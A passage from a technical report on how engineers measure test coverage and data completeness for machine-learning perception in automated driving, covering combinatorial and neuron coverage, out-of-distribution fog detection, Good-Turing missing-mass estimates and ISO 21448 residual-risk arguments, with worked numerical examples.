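Wan and Wang also tried pairwise testing, treating the type and strength of each change as four factors. This took 25 tests per question and found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. With the same number of tests, using the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often, but the ranking is a reason not to treat pairwise coverage as proof of safety.

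In their set-up, the number of tests needed for full pairwise coverage depends on how a team defines the factors. A team that treats the 20 altered pictures as values of one factor and the 20 altered questions as values of another needs all 400 tests. A team that describes the same alterations with four factors needs 25, yet both teams could report 100% pairwise coverage of the same model.

Khadka and colleagues suggest trying combinations of two to five features, because a few features determined most predictions on the tables of customer and credit data they studied. For a driving dataset, a reasonable compromise is to cover all pairs and add three-way combinations of factors that engineers expect to interact, such as rain, darkness and lens dirt.

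### Deciding what to record or label next

A list of missing combinations can also help people choose which examples to label first. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) score each unlabelled example by the missing combinations it would add to the labelled data. Each new t-way combination adds 1/t to the score, for t up to 6.

Suppose the car team has two unlabelled drives through fog at night with a dirty lens, one with a fresh feed and the other with a frozen feed. The first adds one new value, three pairs, three three-way combinations and one full combination, for 1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + 1/4 = 3.75 points. The second adds two values, five pairs, four three-way combinations and one full combination, for about 6.1, so the team would label it first. In tests on six small datasets, the best version of the method, which also uses the model's uncertainty,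 came first in six trials, compared with seven for the strongest conventional method. The coverage score is competitive but not a major advance.

Filling gaps with isolated examples can make results worse. Cody and colleagues tried to adapt their digit network to steep angles by training it further on uncovered images alone, but it didn't improve. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. The network did better when the extra images came from whole regions of the autoencoder's map that contained uncovered images. For the car team, this suggests recording many drives with different kinds and amounts of dirt, rather than one drive for each empty cell.

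The team will also discover new factors after it finishes recording. Gladisch and colleagues simulated this with a model of road layouts that needed 420 tests, then added road friction, with four levels, as the overlooked factor. The team needed 63 more tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random. A depot that left a random tenth of its lenses unwiped, and recorded which ones, would get some of the same protection.

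## Can coverage be measured inside the model or in the data distribution?

Counting combinations works only for factors someone has listed, but two families of methods need no list. One measures how much of the trained network a set of test images exercises, and the other looks for inputs far from most of the training data. Either could in principle reveal a condition that nobody has named. A team planning its next recordings also needs to know whether a poor score shows what to record.

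### The analogy with code coverage

The first family borrows from ordinary software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Suppose a car's software contains the rule "if the newest frame is more than 200 milliseconds old, slow down, otherwise continue". Tests that use only fresh frames execute one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%. The coverage report also shows the untested branch, and an engineer who reads the rule can tell that an old frame is needed to test it.

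*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) names two assumptions that make code coverage useful. Inputs that execute the same code should all succeed or all fail, and a more varied set of tests should execute more of the code. Neither assumption reliably holds for a neural network. Its layers consist of units (also called neurons) that each compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and pass on the result. Every input goes through every unit, so more varied tests don't execute more of the code. Two almost identical inputs can also produce almost the same activity in the units but get different answers, so one can succeed while the other fails.

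Code coverage is also limited, even for ordinary programs, because it measures only code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the rule about old frames, tests with fresh frames could have reached 100% coverage. Similarly, a network trained without images taken through dirty lenses may have no units that respond specifically to dirt.

### Neuron coverage on a small network

Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. A small invented network shows how it works. It receives an image's brightness b and contrast c, each from 0 to 10, and has three hidden units and one output unit:

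- A = max(0, b − c)
- B = max(0, c − 4)
- C = max(0, b + c − 8)
- D = B + C − A − 2

The network reports an obstacle if D is positive. Here are its results for four images.

| Image | b | c | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 | Clear |
| Obstacle | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Obstacle |
| Obstacle, dirty lens | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −5 | Clear (wrong) |
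| Obstacle, low sun | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | −8 | Clear (wrong) |

With a threshold of 0, the first two images activate all three hidden units between them, so neuron coverage is already 100%. The dirty-lens image exposes a dangerous error, but adding it can't raise coverage.

DeepGauge is a set of finer coverage criteria. Most require first running the training data through the network and recording each unit's lowest and highest output. Suppose each hidden unit's output ranged from 0 to 6 in training.

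- K-multisection neuron coverage divides each unit's range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the test outputs reach. With k = 3, the network has nine sections.
- Neuron boundary coverage gives each unit two extra regions, one above its training range and one below, and measures the share of these that the tests reach.
- Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the regions above the range.
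- Top-k neuron coverage measures the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. It doesn't need the training ranges.

| Criterion | First two images | Dirty lens added | Low sun also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| K-multisection, k = 3 | 56% | 78% | 78% |
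| Neuron boundary | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Strong neuron activation | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Both boundary criteria rise for low sun, which pushes unit A beyond its training range, but not for the dirty lens, which leaves every unit within its range. K-multisection coverage rises for the dirty lens, but it would rise by the same amount for a dim, hazy scene with the same brightness and contrast. An engineer can tell from the increase only that A's middle section and C's lowest section used to be empty.

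### Sign changes and surprise

Developers of the most critical aircraft software must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision on its own. If a program brakes when an obstacle is ahead and the car is moving, the tests have to vary each condition while the other stays fixed.

The network version, sign-sign coverage, applies the same idea to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. A pair is covered if, between two test inputs, the first unit switches on or off, every other unit in its layer keeps its on-off state, and the second unit changes sign. In the small network, an image with b = 7 and c = 6 gives A = 1, B = 2, C = 5 and D = 4. Compared with the clear road, only B switches on, and D goes from −4 to 4, so the tests cover the pair B and D.

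This criterion takes a lot of computation because it compares test inputs two at a time, and 5,000 inputs make about 12.5 million pairs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the original paper's results, getting different results for one network and errors for the others.

Surprise adequacy measures how much a test input differs from the training data, as judged by the network's internal activity. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, describe three versions. The distance version is

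surprise = (distance to the nearest training example with the same answer) / (distance from that example to the nearest one with a different answer)

For the dirty-lens image, the network's hidden outputs are (3, 0, 0) and its answer is "clear". Suppose the nearest "clear" training example is (5, 0, 3), and the "obstacle" example nearest to that is (0, 3, 3). The first distance is 3.6 and the second is 5.8, so the surprise, which is their ratio, is 0.62. An ordinary clear road with outputs of (5, 0, 2) would score 0.17. Each output of the dirty-lens image is normal by itself, but the combination is unusual, which this measure can detect. One of the other two versions replaces the ratio with an estimate of how densely training examples surround the input, and the other replaces it with a distance that accounts for correlations between units.

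Testers turn surprise into a coverage measure by dividing the range of surprise values into buckets and counting how many the test set reaches. This count discards the most useful part, which is the surprising images an engineer could inspect, and an empty bucket has no image to look at.

### Full coverage from a handful of images

A coverage score is of little use if almost any test set achieves it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images of handwritten digits brought neuron coverage close to 100%. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) reports that the experimenters also gave inactive neurons random values between 0 and 0.1, so coverage might have been lower without this step.

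Sekhon's own results vary by network. On LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, two images were enough to reach 100% coverage, yet many more errors remained to be found. But ten random images reached only 30.5% coverage on average across LeNet-1 and two larger networks in the same family.

The threshold matters at least as much. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 correctly classified texts through several language models. At a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage was 100% for BERT and 97% for Llama 2. At 0.75, it fell to 83% for BERT and 37% for Llama 2. A team could therefore report nearly full or much lower coverage of the same model with the same tests, depending on the threshold it chose.

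### Does higher coverage go with better models or more faults found?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage is correlated with robustness, meaning resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked each model in three ways and retrained it on the successful attacks, which produced 75 more models. For all 100 models, they calculated coverage by eight criteria and estimated robustness, mainly with a score that approximates the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

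Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Of the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was low and appeared only on CIFAR-10. The comparison used one fixed test set per dataset, so it shows that coverage doesn't identify robust models, but not whether a test set with higher coverage is better.

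Dong and colleagues also compared the coverage that the attack images added with the robustness the model gained from retraining, and found no positive correlation for any criterion. One explanation they offer is that fixing a bug changes a few lines of a program, while retraining can produce a rather different network. The result concerns deliberate attacks, though, and a model could become better at handling fog without becoming harder to attack.

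Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether sets of ordinary test images with higher coverage reveal more faults. Because many errors may have one cause, they grouped misclassified images by visual features and type of mistake, and counted each group as one fault. They drew 60 random sets of each size from each test collection, using five sizes between 100 and 1,000 images, and correlated the coverage of each set with the number of faults it contained. With six combinations of model and dataset, this gave 30 comparisons for each coverage criterion.

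| Measure | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| K-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 30, so most of the coverage criteria did little better than measures unrelated to faults.

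Geometric diversity, in the first row, uses a separate network instead of the tested model. This network, trained on a large general collection of photographs, turns each image into a list of features. The diversity of a set is the determinant of V·Vᵀ, where each row of V holds one image's features. This equals the squared volume of the shape that the images span in feature space. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a unit square, so their diversity is 1. If the second image is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, the diversity falls to 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0.

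The correlations with faults were consistent but modest, mostly around 0.3. The measure can help a team choose a varied test set from images it already has, but that set can't include a condition that none of those images contain.

### Li's criticism, the repairs and Cody's reply

Researchers had often validated coverage criteria with adversarial inputs, which push a network's units into unusual states. Fog and dirty lenses occur naturally, so a team needs to know how the criteria behave on natural inputs. Li and colleagues compared equal-sized test sets of natural images with different shares of errors. According to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), the criteria could not reliably distinguish sets with many errors from sets with few.

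Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage criteria shouldn't treat units separately, because the units in a layer act together and even an "inactive" one can affect the answer. For each layer, their criterion, NLC, computes the variance of each unit's output across the test set and the covariance of each pair of units, then adds up the absolute values. They report that NLC correlates well with the diversity of a test set and helps to find errors.

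In the small network, the first two images give an NLC-style sum of 16.0, before any adjustment for the number of units. Adding the dirty lens raises it to only 16.2, because the new image adds one kind of variation while reducing another. The sum can fall when new images lie close to the average. Ren and colleagues found that adding thousands of misclassified texts lowered NLC for every model they tested. A variant called NLC+ skips inputs that would reduce the score, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

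Xie and colleagues instead trace each answer back along a path made up of the units in each layer that contributed most to it. Their coverage criteria compare the paths of test inputs with those of the training data. Silencing the units on a path changed the network's answer 98.9% of the time on average, so the paths do contain units that affect the answer. They also report that their criteria can distinguish between test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors, a task for which Li and colleagues had found the older criteria inadequate. But a path is still only a list of units, so it doesn't identify conditions such as rain or dirt.

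Cody and colleagues defend coverage against its critics in the 2022 paper that contains the rotated-digit experiment, but they are defending the combination coverage described in the previous section, which doesn't involve the network's units. Their finding that images with a missing pair were harder to recognise supports counting conditions in the data, but it doesn't answer the criticisms of neuron coverage.

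### Results for language models

Most of this research used small image classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The largest transformer had seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The researchers treated the outputs of each layer's main components as neurons and averaged them over all the words in a text. This averaging may dilute the effect of changing one word.

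The researchers tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. One had harmless alterations, such as "How" misspelled as "Htow", and the other had similar alterations that changed the model's answer, such as "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne". They then added each version to the original texts and measured coverage again.

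Coverage rose by nearly the same amount with harmless and harmful alterations, so the criteria were mostly responding to the texts being new. In Llama-type models, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Across all criteria and model types, the average difference was less than a third of a percentage point. There were exceptions, such as neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold, which rose by 1.9 points with the harmless alterations and 4.1 points with the harmful ones in the same Llama-type models.

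The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage increased as the inputs became more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it increased as the categories became more balanced. Using coverage to help generate test inputs produced only about 3% to 5% more errors. A team might therefore use these criteria to check a text collection for variety, but not to judge how well it exposes errors.

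### Finding sparse regions of the training data

The second family of methods starts from the distribution of the data and can find conditions with too few examples, such as the rare traffic sign in the first section. These methods can't detect when the data is adequate but the model failed to learn something from it, which Hodge and colleagues treat as a separate kind of gap.

A dirty lens or fog usually causes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), does not. A pedestrian seen through a smeared lens should still be labeled a pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues include system faults among the causes of covariate shift, such as vibration from a worn sensor mounting or a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If software reads 30 °C as 30 °F, it treats a hot day as one at about −1 °C. That is a normal temperature, so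 a detector could catch the mistake only by comparing the reading with something else, such as the date.

Early work tried to measure coverage within the network's learned representation, where images that the network treats alike lie close together. Mani and colleagues measure the share of each class's test images that lie near the class's centre, where images are easy to classify, and the share that lie near the boundary with another class. They consider a test set better if more of its images lie near the boundaries. When they built new test sets this way, the accuracy of two well-known image classifiers fell by more than 70%.

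One would expect a large fall from tests concentrated where the model is least certain, so it is weak evidence that the original test sets had missed important conditions. The new test cases also came from the feature space, and an engineer can't record a point in that space by driving.

### The fog experiment

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input with a probability close to zero under the training data, and they build two detectors from this definition. The first looks for unfamiliar objects within an image by marking groups of pixels that the model can't assign to a known class. In their examples, it picks out a frisbee and a bear. The second looks for changes that affect the whole image, such as weather, a different camera or a sensor fault.

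The whole-image detector passes each training image through the first part of a trained network and averages the activity in each channel, which gives one list of numbers per image. It does the same for a new image, then estimates how densely the training lists surround the new one. One version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training list, and another fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training lists.

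The training data was Cityscapes, which has no adverse weather. To test the detector, Schmidt and colleagues used versions of the images with three levels of simulated fog, with visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. They repeated the test with fog added to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on roads. Detection is the chance that the mixture version rates a random foggy image as more unusual than a random clear one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last two columns give scores out of 100 for how accurately two models, Prior2Former and U3HS, labelled the pixels of the foggy Cityscapes images.

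| Visibility | Detection, Cityscapes | Detection, Lost and Found | Prior2Former | U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 60.5% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 70.3% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 88.2% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

At least on Cityscapes, the detector often missed light fog but almost always recognised the thickest fog. Schmidt and colleagues consider this acceptable because the fog it missed reduced the models' accuracy less. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence covers only three levels of simulated fog. The accuracy scores are also based on pixel area, so they give very little weight to distant pedestrians, whom fog hides first.

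An unusual condition can hurt one model's performance but not another's. On the Lost and Found dataset, the thickest fog reduced U3HS's score for finding obstacles from 55.8 to 50.1, while Prior2Former's rose from 66.6 to 69.6. A team therefore needs its own model's error rate under an unusual condition to decide whether that condition is a problem.

Small faults are hard to detect because the method averages over the whole image. Schmidt and colleagues simulated a damaged sensor with boxes of white pixels, and the detector didn't reliably flag boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image. In a full Cityscapes image, a square of that size is about 120 pixels wide, large enough to hide a pedestrian 40 metres away.

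A simpler approach is to average the model's uncertainty over all pixels, but this failed. In roughly nine out of ten comparisons, U3HS's average uncertainty was lower for images from Indian roads than for familiar German ones. Low uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that the training data covers a condition.

Density can also mislead when many training images come from one drive. If only one drive in the dataset has a smeared lens, a new image with a similar smear could still have 50 close neighbours, all from that drive, and appear well covered. Counting at most one neighbour per drive would be a simple correction.

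### From a score to something an engineer can record

Suppose a coverage tool reports that unit 412 never exceeded 0.75. Unlike with an untested branch in a program, the engineer can't work out from this what to record. Some tools alter existing images until the unit responds, but they still depend on a list of alterations supplied by a programmer. Sekhon's experiments, for example, changed only brightness, and a search like that can find a harmful level of brightness but will never produce a smear.

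A distribution-based detector is more useful because it flags an actual image, but its score alone doesn't identify the condition. The mixture version distinguished images in ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night driving, from Cityscapes images in 99.89% of comparisons. For A2D2, a set of well-lit daytime recordings from Audi, the figure was 99.86%. Someone therefore has to look at the images to tell a snowstorm from a different camera on a fine day.

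Grouping the flagged images before review makes the work manageable. If a fleet records a million frames and the detector flags 1%, an engineer would have 10,000 images to examine. If software sorts them into 30 groups by visual features, the engineer can look at 20 from each, or 600 in all. One group might show smeared lenses and another a new type of delivery robot. The engineer can then name each condition, add it to the list and plan recordings that vary it.

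Aghababaeyan and colleagues provide some evidence that such groups can be meaningful, although they grouped misclassified images rather than unusual ones. They retrained two classifiers on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the classifiers then recognised 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group, but only 28% and 30% of those in other groups. Images in the same group therefore tended to need the same extra training data.

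Unlike a named list, a distribution-based method can flag an object, a kind of damage or a combination of conditions that no engineer thought of, as long as it makes the image look different. When e-scooters first appeared in traffic, for example, a detector of unfamiliar objects might have flagged them before anyone added them to a list.

But a detector can only flag a condition after a sensor has recorded it, whereas an engineer can list a frozen camera feed before the first car is built. Even after a feed freezes, a detector that scores single images will miss it. Identical images also reduce the volume used to measure geometric diversity to zero, so the team must delete duplicates before calculating it, which removes the evidence of the freeze.

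For the same reason, the team should run the detector on the raw recordings, before cleaning and annotation remove the damaged ones.

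## How can engineers tell whether the list is complete?

Engineers can always add another condition to the list, so they have to decide when it is complete enough. Coverage can't settle this because it measures only the share of listed conditions that have been tested. Suppose a team has tested 38 of the 40 conditions on its list, which is 95% coverage. If 60 conditions matter on the road, the tests include only 63% of them. If the team ran ten tests per condition, the overall pass rate is also a poor estimate of performance in daily traffic, because it gives every condition equal weight even though some occur every hour and others once a year.

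The 95% figure means only that the team tested most of the conditions it had listed. The team needs different evidence to determine whether the list contains every relevant condition and whether the tests reflect how often each condition occurs.

Even the 95% can go out of date when the software changes. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that has to move into a gap between two others. The test may expose a software version that leaves too little distance, but a more cautious version may not change lanes at all, so the test would no longer cover a lane change.

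### When new scenario types stop turning up

Hauer and colleagues judge whether a list of scenario types is complete by using the coupon collector's problem. In one version of the problem, a child buys football stickers in sealed packets, and the goal is to work out how many the child must buy to fill the album. Each recorded scenario is like a sticker, and the album has a space for each scenario type, such as "cut-in". A team doesn't know how many spaces its album should have, so the method adds one extra space.

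1. The team sorts its recorded scenarios into types and calculates each type's share.
2. It adds a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a small probability p, and scales the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
3. A program draws types at random until every type, including the hypothetical one, has come up at least once. It notes the number of draws and repeats the exercise at least 1,000 times.
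4. The team finds the number of draws, S, by which 95% of the runs had a complete set.
5. If the team has recorded more than S scenarios without meeting a new type, it can stop collecting.

The researchers tried this on four distributions. Three are invented, and the fourth, early city, comes from American driving data. The last three columns give S at 95% confidence.

| Distribution | Known types | Probability of the rarest | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
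|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early | 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, later | 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, early | 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, later | 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3/p, and no simulation is needed to see why. If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, it is nearly always the last to appear. The chance that S draws all miss it is (1 − p)^S, the same expression that gave the chance of absence in the first section. Setting this to 5% gives

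S = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The two exceptions are the motorway distributions at p = 0.00001, which need about 11% more draws than the formula predicts. They would fit almost perfectly if p had been 0.000009, so a rounding error in the simulation may be the cause.

The later city distribution needs more draws for a different reason. A run ends only when all its known types have come up, and fifteen of them have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Suppose five types each have a probability of 0.0001. After 30,000 draws, each has a 95% chance of having appeared, but the chance that all five have is 0.95^5, or 77%. Raising this to 95% requires a 99% chance for each type, which takes 4.6/0.0001 = 46,000 draws, almost exactly the simulated figure.

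This extra requirement is hard to justify, because the team has already recorded its rare known types and doesn't need to find them again. If the team only wants to know whether an undiscovered type with probability 0.001 exists, 3,000 recordings are enough, whatever else is in the catalogue.

The stopping rule is also weaker than it sounds. For the later motorway distribution, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recordings, more than the 46,561 needed for 99% confidence at p = 0.0001. They conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no undiscovered type this common exists, but the calculation shows only that any single type this common would have had at least a 99% chance of appearing in the recordings. If traffic contains fifty types of that rarity, the chance that the recordings miss at least one is about 29%.

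Someone also has to choose p, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult. Even if p is as low as 0.00001, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each make two drives a day, with 50 scenarios per drive, will meet a scenario type that rare about 100 times a day.

### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

The coupon model tests for one missing type at a time, but a team may be missing hundreds of types that are each too rare to matter alone. Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen types the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains it with the example of drawing coloured balls from an urn one at a time and putting each one back. The missing mass is the probability that the next ball has a colour that hasn't come up yet.

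The standard estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, needs only two numbers:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

If 12 types occur exactly once in 50,000 recorded scenarios, the estimated probability that a future scenario will be of a type the team has never recorded is 12/50,000 = 0.00024, or about one in 4,200.

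In *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026) derive the formula by leaving out one sample at a time. If the type of the recording left out doesn't occur among the other 49,999, that recording would have surprised a team that had only the others. This is true of 12 of the 50,000 recordings, so the next recording should have about a 12 in 50,000 chance of surprising the team.

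The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing. The same 12 could occur with 24 unseen types that each have a probability of 0.00001, or with 240 that are each ten times rarer. The team might find most of the 24 with more driving, but finding the 240 would take far longer.

The error can also be large compared with the estimate. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a classical bound showing that the typical error for n samples is at most 1/√n, whatever the distribution. For 50,000 samples that is 0.0045, nearly 20 times the estimate of 0.00024. Their own bound is 0.0004 if there are no more than 100 types in all, known and unknown. In practice the error is usually smaller, but a count of 12 can easily vary by three or four by chance.

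With few samples, a single recording can change the estimate considerably. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar work through an example with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. The answers have six meanings, three of which occur only once, so the estimate is 3/15 = 0.20. If one more or one fewer meaning had occurred only once, the estimate would have been 0.27 or 0.13. Their proposed correction moves the estimate towards 0.5, and moves it further when the data are less reliable. It would raise the estimate for the 50,000 scenarios only slightly, from 0.00024 to about 0.00026.

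Lee and Böhme instead use a search algorithm to find a better formula for each dataset. The mean squared error of these formulas was about 80% of the standard estimate's, so the typical error was about 10% smaller. This gain is welcome but unlikely to change a decision about whether to release a car.

When no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. In the later city distribution, the rarest known type would appear about five times in 50,000 recordings, so the estimate would probably be zero. Yet a type with a probability of 0.00001 would have a 61% chance of being absent from those recordings. A team should therefore also report the coupon limit of 3/n, here 0.00006, as the highest plausible probability of any one missing type.

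### Types with too few examples to learn from

For training data, seeing a type once is rarely enough, because a model can't learn what a dirty lens looks like from one dirty lens. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure the total probability of all types that occur fewer than τ times in the data. With τ = 1 this is the missing mass. The Good-Turing method extends to higher values. If 12 types occur once, eight occur twice and five occur three times in 50,000 recordings, then the estimate for τ = 3 is

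(1 × 12 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 5) / 50,000 = 0.00086

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on 1,533 five-second recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. A model has to recognise activities such as walking from this data. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding sensor tilt made 44, and adding movement intensity made 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, and with a still finer division about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings.

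That 95% depends partly on how the researchers divided the recordings, and they could have raised it further by dividing them more finely. They also estimate each type's probability by its share of the recordings, which gives every unseen type a probability of zero and so would always make the missing mass zero. The paper does present the Good-Turing formula, which avoids this problem.

### How driving data breaks the assumptions

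The coupon model and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that samples are independent, that conditions stay the same and that everyone agrees on the types. Driving data can break all three assumptions.

Scenarios from one drive share the weather, the road and the state of the lens. Suppose the 50,000 scenarios come from 500 drives, and 30 types occur several times each but only within a single drive, such as "vehicle ahead brakes, lens smeared", which occurs 40 times on the one afternoon when the lens was dirty. The estimate leaves out these 30 types because each was seen more than once, so the team would expect a new type on about one drive in 42. If the team instead counts all 42 types confined to a single drive (these 30 plus the 12 seen only once) and divides by 500 drives, it should expect a new type about once every 12 drives. Counting by drive is a simple correction. *Just Wing It*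 (2024) gives a more formal treatment for sequences in which each sample depends on the one before.

The invented motorway example by Hauer and colleagues shows how dependence between samples might look in practice. The catalogue grows from 15 scenario types after 1,000 recordings to 45 after 50,000, and every type has a probability of at least 0.003. If the samples were independent, each of the 30 later types would have had at most a 5% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 recordings, so the team should have missed one or two types rather than 30. A real team would see this pattern if its first 1,000 scenarios came from one stretch of road.

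Conditions also change between recording and use. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains. A software update can cause camera freezes that the old version never produced. If a script deletes frozen frames, more driving will not add them to the recordings.

Disagreement about types matters most when the list leaves something out. If the types describe only traffic, a cut-in seen through a smeared lens counts as an ordinary cut-in. The missing mass can then fall almost to zero even though the data contain hardly any dirty lenses. Hauer and colleagues note a related problem when software groups the scenarios, because the number of groups depends on how the software measures similarity. Certification authorities may also find such groups hard to interpret.

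Adee and colleagues test for scenes that don't fit the experts' list, and their test doesn't depend on counting types. At a significance level of 5%, about 50 scenes in 1,000 should fail the test by chance. If 90 fail, the list is probably missing a condition that affects the recordings.

### From unseen types to residual risk

These estimates are useful under ISO 21448, which requires statistical evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. After release, they monitor the vehicles, partly to check whether their estimate was accurate.

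A missing mass can be the start of such an argument. If a car meets one scenario a minute, a missing mass of 0.00024 means 0.0144 unknown scenarios an hour, or one every 69 hours. The risk per hour is then

risk = (scenarios per hour) × (missing mass) × (share of unknown scenarios that cause harm)

If one in 1,000 unknown scenarios caused an accident, there would be about one accident every 69,000 hours. But nobody can measure that fraction, because nobody has seen the scenarios. A team could assume unknown scenarios are as dangerous as rare known ones, though this is optimistic if engineers designed the car to handle the known ones. It could also assume every unknown scenario causes an accident. This gives a safe upper limit on the accident rate, but few cars would pass a test based on it.

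JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025) takes a different route to the same estimate. JHP, a German reliability consultancy, records the moment at which each new scenario type turns up during a measurement campaign and fits a curve to the slowing rate of discovery. It uses the Crow-AMSAA model, which engineers developed to track how reliability improves during testing. The expected number of types after t hours is

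N(t) = λ · t^β

where β is below 1 if discoveries are slowing down. Suppose a campaign has found 150 types after 1,000 hours and 300 after 10,000. Ten times the driving has doubled the number of types, so β is about 0.3. The current rate of discovery is β · N/t = 0.3 × 300/10,000 = 0.009 an hour, or one new type every 110 hours. Reducing that rate to a tenth would take about 27 times as much driving.

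Because the method uses the order of discoveries, a team can see when a new region or season makes the discovery rate jump. But the curve never reaches zero, and it predicts later discoveries well only if they follow the same pattern as earlier ones. JHP presents the result as a contribution to the safety analysis, which seems right because the rate of new scenarios can differ from the rate of dangerous ones.

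According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard uses the "occurrence" of a triggering condition to assess risk but apparently never defines the term. The paper proposes defining it as the probability of encountering the condition while the system is operating. A team still has to decide whether to measure this per hour, per drive or per scenario, and the choice can change the number by a factor of a hundred.

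The team also can't multiply the probability of a condition by that of a scenario to find how often they occur together, unless the two are independent. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* points out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for dependence between conditions and scenarios if they use a scenario's rarity to argue that the risk is low. Suppose low sun affects 2% of driving and 5% of scenarios are cut-ins. Multiplying gives 0.1%. But low sun often coincides with rush hour, and if 15% of scenarios in low sun are cut-ins, the correct figure is 0.3%.

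### A probabilistic model for automatic trains

The methods so far estimate probabilities from recordings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) has engineers write the probabilities into the operational design domain (ODD), and demonstrates this for automatic trains. Wiesbrock argues that testers can't judge a learned system by whether it passes every test, because it will always get some inputs wrong. They can only measure how often it fails, and that rate depends on which inputs they test.

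He illustrates this with a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers each check it with 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

If the developer has promised 90% in Germany, the first tester would pass the system and the second would fail it, although they agree on how well it recognises each animal. Both could have got 90.7% by weighting their results by the actual ratio of dogs to cats, about three to four.

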